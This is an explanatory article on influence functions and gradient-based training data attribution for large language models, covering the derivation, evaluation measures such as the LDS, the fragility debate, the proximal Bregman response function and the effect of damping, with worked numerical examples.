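# Influence functions and gradient-based data attribution for large language models

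## What does it mean for training data to influence a language model's output?

Training data attribution scores each example in a model's training data by its effect on a chosen behaviour. For a large language model, the examples are mostly documents such as web pages and books, and the behaviour might be an answer to a factual question, a line of code or a refusal to help. Gradient-based attribution computes these scores from derivatives of the trained model, so researchers don't have to train a new model for every document they want to study. Its best-known tool is the influence function, an idea from 1970s statistics that machine learning researchers took up in 2017.

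### How a language model learns from documents

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its parameters, which number in the billions for a large model, determine those probabilities. Training adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts real text better, and "better" means a lower loss. For a document $z$ with tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, the loss is

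$$L(z,\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together. A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6.

The gradient of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter, showing how the loss changes as that parameter changes. At each step, the training program takes a batch of documents, combines their gradients, and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Engineers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, during training. The first and longest stage, pretraining, uses a huge general corpus. Fine-tuning then continues training on a smaller, chosen set, such as sample conversations that show how an assistant should reply.

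Training does not record which document led to which ability. Each update combines many documents, and every later update starts from the parameters the earlier ones produced.

### Influence as a counterfactual

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) asked what a model would have predicted if a given training example had been missing or slightly different. Most researchers still frame the question this way. Influence in this sense is counterfactual, because it compares the actual model with a hypothetical one trained on the changed data.

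*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) formalizes influence by giving each training document $i$ a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss during training. A weight of 1 leaves the loss unchanged, 0 removes the document, and 2 makes it count double. Training with these document weights produces a model, and a measurement on that model produces a number, so the number is a function $f(w)$ of the weights. Attribution means determining how $f$ changes when the weights change.

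That number, the query, expresses the output or behaviour under study in a form that one can differentiate with respect to the parameters. For the prompt "Marie Curie was born in", a natural choice is the log-probability of "Warsaw". Many papers use the loss instead, which has the opposite sign, so their formulas can look reversed. The choice of query matters because, as *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out, a document can score highly by sharing a feature that merely occurs alongside the feature of interest. In its work on grammar, the paper therefore also subtracts a document's score for "The boy hurt herself" from its score for "The boy hurt himself", which leaves only what differs between the two sentences.

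The leave-one-out effect of a document is the change in the query's value from retraining the model without that document. Suppose the log-probability of "Warsaw" is −1.0 for the full model and −1.3 for a model trained without document $z$. The change is −0.3. The document's score is the negative of this change, +0.3, so a positive score here always means that the document makes the output more likely.

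Nobody can compute leave-one-out effects directly for a large corpus. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, pretrained a model with 8 billion parameters on 365 million passages, about 160 billion tokens. Measuring the effect of leaving out each passage in turn would take 365 million more pretraining runs, or a million years if each run took a day and the runs were done one after another.

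Even with unlimited computing, the effect is harder to pin down than its definition suggests. Training involves chance, in the starting parameters and in the order of the documents, so two runs on identical data give different models. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of a prediction $\hat f$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f-\mathbb{E}[f])^2\big].$$

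A better attribution method can shrink the first part, but the second comes from chance alone, so no method can attribute it to data. Researchers can average over many retrainings to make a claim about the training recipe, or fix the starting point and the data order to make a claim about one particular model. These claims can differ, and papers do not always make clear which one they make.

Redundancy causes a separate difficulty. If two documents give the same fact in the same words, removing either one may barely change the model's output, although removing both would change it noticeably. Shapley values, from game theory, address this by averaging a document's effect over all possible subsets of the other documents. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) notes that an exact calculation needs $2^n$ training runs for $n$ documents, which is about a trillion for forty documents.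 Most practical methods instead assume that the effect of removing a group is roughly the sum of its members' leave-one-out effects. This assumption fails when documents in the group are redundant.

### Influence, factual support and resemblance

People who ask where a model "got" an answer may want to know which documents changed the output, which state the fact, or which resemble the query. These can be different documents. In the Curie example, a biography might state her birthplace, while the sentence "Pierre Curie was born in Paris" resembles the query but doesn't support the answer. A list of Polish scientists from Warsaw could raise the probability of the right answer even if it never mentions her.

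In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) set up the task of fact tracing, which means finding the training examples that taught a model a given assertion. They label an example as correct if it expresses the fact, but acknowledge that this label is imperfect, because a model could learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that mentions only Honolulu. Chang and colleagues found a real case of this. For a query about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top-scoring passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which does not entail that he spoke Dutch but makes it a sensible guess.

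The training examples that most influence a model's answer can differ from the ones that state the relevant fact. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) give the clearest evidence of this in *TRAK*. They fine-tuned a 300-million-parameter language model on short encyclopaedia abstracts and picked 50 questions that it then answered correctly. When they fine-tuned again without the abstracts that state the facts, accuracy on those questions fell by 12%. It fell by 10% without the abstracts most similar in wording, and by 34% without the ones that their gradient-based method ranked highest.

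This is surprising because the model should have had no direct source for the facts once the abstracts stating them were gone. Park and colleagues suggest that some labels may be wrong, or that the model may combine facts, such as "the largest pyramid is in Giza" and "Giza is a city in Egypt". It may also pick up a pattern, learning from "a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" what to call a person from Korea. Pretraining probably contributes too, since models of this family had already been trained on Wikipedia and may have needed only a little further training in the right format to produce a fact. Even with these explanations, we can't assume that the answer depends most on the documents that state the fact.

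Resemblance is the easiest of these properties to measure. The standard tool is BM25, a text search method that ranks documents by weighted word overlap and never consults the model. A common form of its score for document $d$ and query $q$ is

$$\sum_{t \in q} \mathrm{idf}(t)\,\frac{n_{t}\,(k+1)}{n_{t} + k\,(1 - b + b\,\ell_d/\bar\ell)},$$

where $n_t$ counts how often word $t$ occurs in the document, $\mathrm{idf}(t)$ is larger for rarer words, and $\ell_d/\bar\ell$ is the document's length relative to the average. The constants $k$ and $b$ limit the credit for repeating a word and for being long.

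Word overlap can mislead. *FASTTRACK* (2024) gives a case in which the top two BM25 results for one query had nearly the same wording but gave different figures for a media company's monthly audience, 221 million and 95 million. BM25 also did much worse after a paraphraser reworded the queries. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds "lexical distractors" to its benchmark, which copy the query's format but describe something irrelevant to it.

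A training example's similarity to a test example doesn't determine how much it influences the model's output, or even whether it helps or hurts. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and found that some training images of 7s made it worse at recognising a test image of a 7, although pixel similarity implied that all of them should help.

### Three families of methods

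The methods in use differ mainly in what they compare.

| Family | How it scores a document | Main cost | What the score addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining-based | Compares models trained on different subsets of the data | Many training runs | Influence, measured |
| Gradient-based | Compares the document's gradient with the query's, usually after a correction for curvature | Gradients for every document, from one model or a few | Influence, estimated |
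| Text similarity | Counts shared words, or compares vectors that summarise meaning | One index of the corpus | Resemblance, and often factual support |

Retraining-based methods don't have to remove documents one at a time. The datamodels method, for example, trains models on many random subsets of the data and fits one score per document to the results. Park and colleagues treat these scores as a kind of oracle, but estimating them accurately can take tens or hundreds of thousands of training runs. The boundaries between the families are also slightly blurred. Some similarity methods depend on the language model because they compare its internal representations, though they use no gradients. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides the field more finely, separating gradient-based methods that use only the final model from those that follow the training run.

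Gradient-based attribution methods come from robust statistics, which studies how far a few odd data points can shift an estimate. An outlier can move a mean a long way but hardly affect a median. Frank Hampel formalised this sensitivity in a 1974 paper on the "influence curve". Koh and Liang applied the idea to deep learning in 2017, testing it on small image classifiers. For some years, the computation required limited researchers to models with at most hundreds of millions of parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, though they could search only a fraction of the pretraining corpus. A year later, Chang and colleagues used a smaller model and scored all 365 million passages in its pretraining corpus.

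### How researchers test the scores

Retraining once per document takes too much compute, but a small model can be retrained a few hundred times, each time with many documents left out. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) of Park and colleagues uses models retrained this way, each on a random subset of the training data. For each subset, the sum of its documents' attribution scores serves as a prediction of the query's value under the model trained on that subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual values, averaged over queries.

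In an invented example, four documents have scores A = 0.5, B = 0.3, C = 0.1 and D = −0.2. The query is the log-probability of "Warsaw", and each of six models trains on two of the documents.

| Trained on | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Actual log-probability | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.8 | 1 | −1.2 | 2 |
| A, C | 0.6 | 2 | −0.9 | 1 |
| B, C | 0.4 | 3 | −1.6 | 4 |
| A, D | 0.3 | 4 | −1.5 | 3 |
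| B, D | 0.1 | 5 | −2.1 | 5 |
| C, D | −0.1 | 6 | −2.4 | 6 |

Four of the six ranks are off by one. Spearman's formula gives $1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.89$, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. The model trained on A and B did worse than its sum predicted, which could happen if A and B largely repeat each other.

The LDS depends only on the order of the predictions, so scores ten times too large would give the same 0.89. It also depends on how much data each subset leaves out, because a sum of small effects predicts the result less accurately as more data is removed. Two LDS figures are therefore comparable only if their subsets left out similar amounts of data.

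When retraining a model even a hundred times would take too much compute, Chang and colleagues use the tail-patch score. They start from the final checkpoint, take one extra training step on a single retrieved document, and record the change in the probability of the target text. They average this change over the top ten documents for each query and then over all queries. The test takes little compute and does involve the model. But it measures a document's effect at the end of training, which may differ from its effect when the model first trained on it. If the model learned the document's content much earlier, the extra step may produce almost no change, even if the document originally had a large effect.

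Other measures test factual support, and they need labels marking which documents state the fact. Mean reciprocal rank looks at how far down the list the first such document appears:

$$\mathrm{MRR} = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\frac{1}{r_1} + \frac{1}{r_2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{r_n}\Big).$$

Here $r_j$ is that document's position in the list for the $j$-th of $n$ queries. If the first supporting document comes 1st, 4th and 10th for three queries, the MRR is $(1 + 0.25 + 0.1)/3 = 0.45$. Precision in the top ten is the share of the ten highest-ranked documents that support the fact. Papers often report recall in the top ten as well, and here definitions vary. Chang and colleagues count the share of facts with at least one supporting document in the top ten, while others count the share of all supporting documents that appear there. By that stricter count a method can look poor while making no mistakes: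 in one of Akyürek and colleagues' tests on invented facts, a gradient-based method had a precision above 99% and a recall of 8%, simply because each fact had far more than ten supporting examples.

These measures also depend heavily on how many documents a method has to search. Chang and colleagues found that Park and colleagues' method reached an MRR of 0.401 with about 300 wrong candidates per query, but only 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences.

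## How can the effect of removing a document be predicted without retraining?

Ideally, training leaves a model's parameters at a minimum of the training loss. Removing a document changes the loss a little and shifts that minimum. The influence function estimates the shift from the gradient and curvature of the loss at the trained parameters, so it needs no retraining. Statisticians also call this estimate the infinitesimal jackknife.

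### From a small change in weight to a score

Suppose that training on $N$ documents finds the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i,\theta).$$

Now give one document $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The minimum moves, and its new position depends on $\epsilon$:

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \big[\,J(\theta) + \epsilon\,L(z,\theta)\,\big].$$

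Setting $\epsilon = 1/N$ amounts to adding a second copy of the document, and $\epsilon = -1/N$ removes it.

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every $\epsilon$

$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Because the left side stays at zero as $\epsilon$ varies, its derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ is zero too:

$$\big[\nabla^2 J(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla^2 L(z,\theta(\epsilon))\big]\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\theta(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

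At $\epsilon = 0$ the second term in the brackets vanishes. The first is then the Hessian $H = \nabla^2 J(\theta^*)$, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes its curvature. Solving for the rate of change gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

The predicted effect of removing the document is this rate multiplied by $-1/N$. This assumes that the rate stays constant from $\epsilon = 0$ to $\epsilon = -1/N$.

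A query $f(\theta)$ changes because the parameters change, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{df}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = \nabla f(\theta^*)^\top \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

If $f$ is the log-probability of an output $q$, it equals minus the output's loss, and the two minus signs cancel:

$$\mathrm{score}(z,q) = \nabla L(q,\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

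The predicted drop in log-probability from removing the document is the score divided by $N$. Because $N$ is the same for every document, leaving out the division doesn't affect the ranking.

Sign conventions differ between papers, which causes a lot of confusion. Sindlinger and colleagues write the score as above. Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front because they track how the loss on a test example changes as the training example gains weight, so helpful examples have negative scores. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) keep that convention in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, while *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses it.

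### What the derivation assumes

The derivation requires a loss that is twice differentiable. The loss must also have a unique minimum, since otherwise $\theta(\epsilon)$ could refer to more than one set of parameters. Training must have reached that minimum, since otherwise the gradient at the trained parameters isn't zero. The curvature must be positive in every direction, which guarantees that $H$ has an inverse.

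Koh and Liang guarantee most of this by assuming that the training loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. Logistic regression, a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, meets this condition once the training loss includes a small penalty on large parameters (L2 regularisation). Neural networks usually don't meet it because their losses have flat and downward-curving directions. Their training also tends to stop before reaching a minimum, which changes what the formula estimates.

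The smoothness assumption can fail even for a convex model. Koh and Liang applied the formula to a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss has a kink, and it considerably overestimated the effect of removing examples. The second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink, so it doesn't reflect how close an example is to the kink. The researchers kept the trained model but replaced the kink with a smooth curve when computing influence, and the predictions then had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining.

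### Predicting a mean without one of its numbers

A simple example is a model with one parameter, a constant $\theta$ fitted to the numbers 1, 2 and 6. If the loss for each number $x$ is $\tfrac12(\theta - x)^2$, the total loss is lowest when $\theta$ is the mean, 3.

The gradient of the loss on the 6 at the fitted value is $3 - 6 = -3$, and the curvature of the average loss is 1. The formula therefore gives $d\theta/d\epsilon = -1 \times (-3) = 3$. Removing the 6 means setting $\epsilon = -1/3$, so the predicted change in the constant is $-1$, from 3 to 2. Refitting to 1 and 2 gives 1.5, so the prediction has the right direction but is too small.

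Here it is easy to refit for any weight, because $\theta(\epsilon) = (3 + 6\epsilon)/(1 + \epsilon)$.

| Weight on the 6 | $\epsilon$ | Predicted constant | Refitted constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (a second copy) | 1/3 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| ½ | −1/6 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 0 (removed) | −1/3 | 2 | 1.5 |

The predicted effect is a straight line in $\epsilon$, tangent to the curve of the true effect at $\epsilon = 0$. As Grosse and colleagues note, the first-order formula treats the effects of adding and removing an example as equal and opposite. In this example the true effects are not quite equal in size, so the formula overestimates the effect of adding a second copy and underestimates the effect of removal.

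For $N$ numbers with mean $m$, removing the number $x$ moves the mean by $(m - x)/(N-1)$, while the formula predicts $(m - x)/N$. The true change is therefore the prediction times $N/(N-1)$. This factor is 1.5 for three numbers, about 1.01 for a hundred, and almost exactly 1 for a million.

The error comes from the example's own curvature, the term that vanished at $\epsilon = 0$. Removing the 6 also removes a third of the total curvature, so the constant moves further than the formula predicts.

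### Why the score needs the Hessian

With a single parameter, the Hessian only rescales the scores. With more parameters it can change their order.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and its training loss has curvature 100 along the first and 1 along the second. The loss gradient is (10, 0) for document A, (0, 1) for document B, and (1, 1) for the query.

| | Plain dot product with the query | Hessian-corrected score |
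|---|---|---|
| Document A | $10 \times 1 + 0 \times 1 = 10$ | $10 \times \tfrac{1}{100} \times 1 = 0.1$ |
| Document B | $0 \times 1 + 1 \times 1 = 1$ | $1 \times \tfrac{1}{1} \times 1 = 1$ |

The plain dot product puts A far ahead, but the corrected score puts B ahead by the same factor of ten. A pulls ten times harder on the parameters, but along a direction in which the rest of the data resists strongly. Moving the first parameter by one unit raises the opposing gradient by 100, so A's pull of 10 is balanced after a shift of only 0.1. B's pull of 1 meets an opposing gradient that grows by only 1 per unit, so it shifts the second parameter by a full unit. (Both shifts are per unit of $\epsilon$.)

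Koh and Liang similarly describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of the other training points' resistance to the removal of one. Without it, the formula could not identify the harmful 7s in their test with handwritten 1s and 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images is never negative either, and the sign of the score therefore depended only on the labels.

### One calculation for all documents

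The score is the product of the query's gradient, the inverse Hessian and the document's gradient. The order of multiplication doesn't change the result, but it greatly affects how much computation it takes.

Starting from the document's side, one computes $H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$, the predicted shift in the parameters. This has to be done again for each document. Starting from the query's side, one computes

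$$v = H^{-1}\,\nabla L(q,\theta^*)$$

once, and each document's score is then the dot product $v^\top \nabla L(z_i,\theta^*)$. For ten queries and a million documents, this means ten calculations with the inverse Hessian instead of a million. Grosse and colleagues count the ability to work in this order among the main computational advantages of influence functions over retraining.

Measuring every document's effect by retraining requires a separate run for each one, because training a model without one document doesn't directly show the effect of removing any other. Influence functions need a gradient for every document, but computing all of these gradients takes roughly as much work as one training pass through the corpus.

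The same saving in computation helps when predicting the model itself under many different weightings of the data. In *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) point out that once the Hessian has been factorised, each new weighting takes only about as much computation as multiplying a matrix by a vector. On problems such as cross-validation, which normally requires many refits, they found that this could be ten times faster than refitting.

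The single calculation with the inverse Hessian can itself require a lot of computation. Zhu and Cangelosi estimate that with $n$ examples and $p$ parameters, building the matrix takes about $np^2$ operations and inverting it takes about $p^3$. A classifier with 7,840 parameters has a Hessian with about 61 million entries, which an ordinary computer can store. The Hessian of a language model with 8 billion parameters has $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so nobody can apply the formula to such a model without approximating the Hessian.

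### How accurate the formula is for convex models

When its assumptions hold and data are plentiful, the formula predicts the results of retraining very well. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression model on 55,000 images of handwritten digits and picked a test image that it misclassified. They then removed each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on that test image, one at a time, and retrained the model. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) got a similar result for regularised logistic regression on two medical datasets, where every source of error they measured was small.

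Giordano and colleagues prove that when a fixed number of examples is removed from a training set of $N$, the error in the predicted parameters shrinks at least as fast as $1/N^2$, provided that no single gradient grows without limit as data are added. If only the average squared gradient stays bounded, they can guarantee just $1/N$. For example, removing $x$ from $N$ numbers with mean $m$ changes the mean by $(m-x)/(N-1)$. The predicted change is $(m-x)/N$, so the error is $(m-x)/(N(N-1))$, which fits the faster rate.

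These results assume a fixed number of parameters, and the formula becomes less accurate when a model has nearly as many parameters as examples, or more. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, tested logistic regression on image, text and audio data, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the examples at a time. On film reviews described by 512 features, the formula worked well when examples far outnumbered features, but became less accurate as the researchers shrank the training set. On a set of 1,800 dog and fish images with 2,048 features, it was accurate only under strong regularisation. The formula usually underestimated the effect of removal, as in the example of the mean.

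They correct for this by multiplying each example's predicted effect by $1/(1-h)$, where $h$ is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the fit at that point depends on the point itself. When the model is a single constant, every example has leverage $1/N$, so the correction equals the factor $N/(N-1)$.

Leverage also explains why the number of parameters matters. In ordinary linear regression the leverages add up to the number of parameters $d$, so the average over $N$ examples is $d/N$. With 512 parameters, the typical correction is about 1.3% for 40,000 examples and a factor of two for 1,024. Because leverage varies from one example to the next, the uncorrected formula can get the ranking of effects wrong as well as their size. The error is largest for unusual examples, which are often the ones an investigator wants to find. When Rubinstein and Hopkins planted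 mislabelled images in a training set of cars and trucks, the uncorrected formula tended to underestimate the effect of removing them, while the corrected one came much closer.

The Newton step is a more thorough correction, which replaces $H$ with the Hessian of the remaining data. It is exact for squared error. In the example of 1, 2 and 6, the remaining curvature is 2/3 instead of 1, so the Newton step correctly predicts a fall of $1 \div \tfrac23 = 1.5$. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) compares the two methods for logistic regression on random data with many more examples than parameters. When one randomly chosen example is removed, the typical error is about $d/n^2$ for the Newton step and $d^{3/2}/n^2$ for the influence function, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 parameters, the influence function's error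 is roughly ten times larger.

Researchers rarely use the Newton step at scale because it needs a new inverse Hessian for every set of removed examples, while the influence function reuses the same one. For many purposes, the influence function is good enough even when it underestimates the effect. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) removed groups of up to a quarter of the training data from regularised logistic regression models. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects ranged from 0.89 to 0.99.

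## What does the formula estimate when training stops short of a minimum?

Language models don't satisfy the assumptions behind the influence function. Researchers still apply a modified version of the formula to them, but it estimates something other than the result of leave-one-out retraining.

### Which assumptions fail

A model with two parameters can show the problems. Suppose it outputs their product $ab$, the target is 1, and the loss is $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$. Every pair whose product is 1 fits perfectly, including (1, 1), (2, ½) and (4, ¼), and the starting parameters determine which pair training reaches.

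At (1, 1) the loss has curvature 2 in the direction that raises both parameters together, and curvature 0 in the direction that raises one and lowers the other. Because one curvature is zero, the Hessian has no inverse and the formula is undefined.

Suppose training stops early, at (½, ½). The gradient there isn't zero, and the curvature in the direction that raises both parameters is −0.25. The formula divides by the curvature, so the negative value reverses the sign of the predicted shift. The formula then wrongly predicts that giving an example more weight makes the model worse at that example.

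*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problems in real networks. Most curvatures of a neural network's Hessian are close to zero. In one of the paper's image classifiers, the most negative curvature was about −5, while the regularisation meant to stabilise the calculation was around 0.0001.

They also prove that the influence function can be correct even when the loss is non-convex. If the gradient is zero at the trained parameters and no curvature is exactly zero, reweighting a document shifts that point slightly, and the influence function correctly gives the rate of the shift. But a model retrained from scratch is not guaranteed to reach the shifted point, because it could end up at parameters far away.

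### The dispute over fragility

Koh and Liang found that influence estimates agreed well with retraining for one small neural network. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested whether this held for larger ones. Their networks ranged from a tiny one for the Iris dataset (150 flowers) to a 50-layer image classifier for ImageNet (1.2 million training photographs). They removed training examples one at a time, mostly high-scoring ones, and continued training from the trained parameters. Then they compared the predicted and actual changes in the loss on a test example.

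On Iris, where they could compute the exact Hessian, the rank correlation was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.51 for one trained without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. On handwritten digits, it fell from 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters to 0.22 for a 50-layer one. For a single small network, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test examples. On ImageNet, it was below 0.15 for both test images they tried.

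The ImageNet experiment also showed that the retraining results were unreliable. When Basu and colleagues continued training without removing any photographs, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679. A change of that size can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph out of 1.2 million.

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, questioned how the earlier work had measured fragility. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times, found no statistically significant effect of depth or width, and attributed the earlier trend to too few repetitions. An effect may still exist, because a non-significant result can't rule one out and they retrained only the last layer of each network.

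Epifano and colleagues also objected to the test itself. They showed two cases with the same rank correlation, about 0.85, but the predicted effects were close to the actual ones in one case and far off in the other. On handwritten digits, the test loss also jumped around during continued training, which suggests that the model was leaving the minimum it had started from. Correlations still fell sharply in their larger networks, though, and they acknowledged that they couldn't say where the testing procedure fails.

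### Five sources of disagreement

Bae and colleagues had already offered an explanation in 2022. They went from full retraining to the influence estimate in five steps, each changing one thing, and measured how much the model's outputs changed at each step. The table gives their results for a small two-layer language model trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text.

| Source | What changes at this step | Distance between outputs |
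|---|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining starts from the trained parameters instead of the original random ones | 57.9 |
| Proximity gap | A penalty keeps the parameters near their trained values | 30.8 |
| Non-convergence gap | A penalty on changing the model's outputs replaces the training loss | 61.7 |
| Linearisation error | A straight-line estimate replaces the actual response | 5.0 |
| Solver error | An approximate calculation replaces the exact matrix inverse | 3.3 |

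The three gaps are much larger than the two errors, and the researchers found the same pattern in their image and regression networks. They call only the last two "errors" because a gap is a difference between two questions. On this account, influence functions disagree with retraining mainly because they estimate a different quantity from the one retraining measures.

Because of the non-convergence gap, retraining isn't always the better standard. If a model has stopped early, any further training improves it in ways unrelated to the removed example. Bae and colleagues isolated the effect of removal by continuing training twice, with and without the example, and taking the difference. On handwritten digits, this raised the rank correlation with influence estimates from −0.14 to 0.53.

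### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues then wrote down the question that the formula does answer. Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at which training stopped. The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) gives the new parameters when document $z$ receives extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta,\theta^s) + \epsilon\,L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2 .$$

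The first term penalises changes in the model's outputs on the training documents. Write $y_i$ for the outputs on document $i$, $y_i^s$ for their values when training stopped, and $\ell_i$ for the loss as a function of the outputs. Then

$$D_i = \ell_i(y_i) - \ell_i(y_i^s) - \nabla \ell_i(y_i^s)^\top (y_i - y_i^s).$$

This is a Bregman divergence, the height of the loss above its tangent at the current outputs. The loss is convex in the outputs, though not in the parameters, so $D_i$ is never negative and is zero when the outputs stay the same. For a language model's usual loss, the divergence measures how far the new next-token probabilities are from the old ones. The token that came next in the text cancels out, so the term penalises changes to the old predictions whether they were right or wrong.

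The second term changes the weight of document $z$, as in the original derivation. The third penalises moving the parameters away from $\theta^s$, and the damping $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty.

When $\epsilon = 0$, both penalties are zero at $\theta^s$, so $\theta^s$ is a minimum of this objective however early training stopped. For other values of $\epsilon$, the gradient at the new minimum must be zero:

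$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i^\top\big[\nabla\ell_i(y_i) - \nabla\ell_i(y_i^s)\big] + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta) + \lambda(\theta-\theta^s) = 0,$$

where the matrix $J_i$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. Now differentiate with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$. The bracket is zero there, so changes in $J_i$ contribute nothing, and what remains is

$$(G + \lambda I)\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z,\theta^s) = 0, \qquad G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i^\top H_i J_i ,$$

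where $H_i$ is the Hessian of $\ell_i$ with respect to the outputs. The matrix $G$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian. Solving for the rate of change and applying the chain rule gives the score that researchers use for language models:

$$\mathrm{score}(z,q) = \nabla L(q,\theta^s)^\top (G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^s).$$

$G$ never has negative curvature. In the example of $ab$ at (½, ½), it has curvature 0.5 in the direction where the Hessian has −0.25. $G$ can still have zero curvature in some directions, but $G + \lambda I$ is invertible for any positive damping $\lambda$.

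Researchers first adopted the Gauss-Newton Hessian and damping to fix numerical problems. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still presents the PBRF as the way to avoid the classical assumptions.

 

*Steering by Influence* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the damped formula is the exact influence function for the PBRF rather than an approximation to the classical one.

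Leave-one-out retraining shows how a model trained without the document would have answered. The PBRF measures how the current model's answer changes when the document is given slightly more or less weight, while the model's other predictions and its parameters stay close to their present values.

Influence estimates match the PBRF much better than they match retraining. When Bae and colleagues removed random training images from five image classifiers, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.52 to 0.99 with the PBRF and −0.08 to 0.12 with retraining from scratch. The PBRF can itself help find mislabeled data. After the researchers gave random labels to a tenth of a set of digit images, checking the 20% that the PBRF ranked as most influential uncovered over 80% of the wrong labels.

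Still, a close match to the PBRF doesn't show that a score describes what happened in training. Grosse and colleagues tested their language model scores against the PBRF but did not test how well the PBRF itself captures training. Because the PBRF stays close to the trained parameters, they expect it to miss large reorganisations of a model, such as the formation of complex internal circuits.

### Damping changes the question

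Damping can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example with two parameters, document A's gradient points along a direction of curvature 100 and document B's along one of curvature 1. With damping $\lambda$, the scores are $10/(100+\lambda)$ for A and $1/(1+\lambda)$ for B.

| Damping | Score of A | Score of B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 1.000 | B |
| 1 | 0.099 | 0.500 | B |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.091 | Tie |
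| 100 | 0.050 | 0.010 | A |
| 1,000 | 0.0091 | 0.0010 | A |

As the damping grows, A's score approaches ten times B's, the ratio given by the plain dot product. Damping has little effect in directions where the curvature is much larger than $\lambda$. Where the curvature is much smaller, damping almost entirely prevents the document from moving the parameters. B's influence lies entirely in a direction of low curvature, so damping removes most of B's score.

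The two rankings differ because damping changes what the score describes, not because either is a numerical mistake. With little damping, the score describes a model that can move far in directions the other documents hardly constrain, while with heavy damping it describes a model that must stay almost where it is. Two papers that use different damping values therefore measure somewhat different things, even if their methods are otherwise the same.

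This also makes damping hard to tune. Bae and colleagues found that raising it reduced both the linearisation error and the solver error but widened the proximity gap. A researcher who checks only how precisely they have solved the formula would favour heavy damping, even though it moves what the formula estimates further from the effect of retraining.

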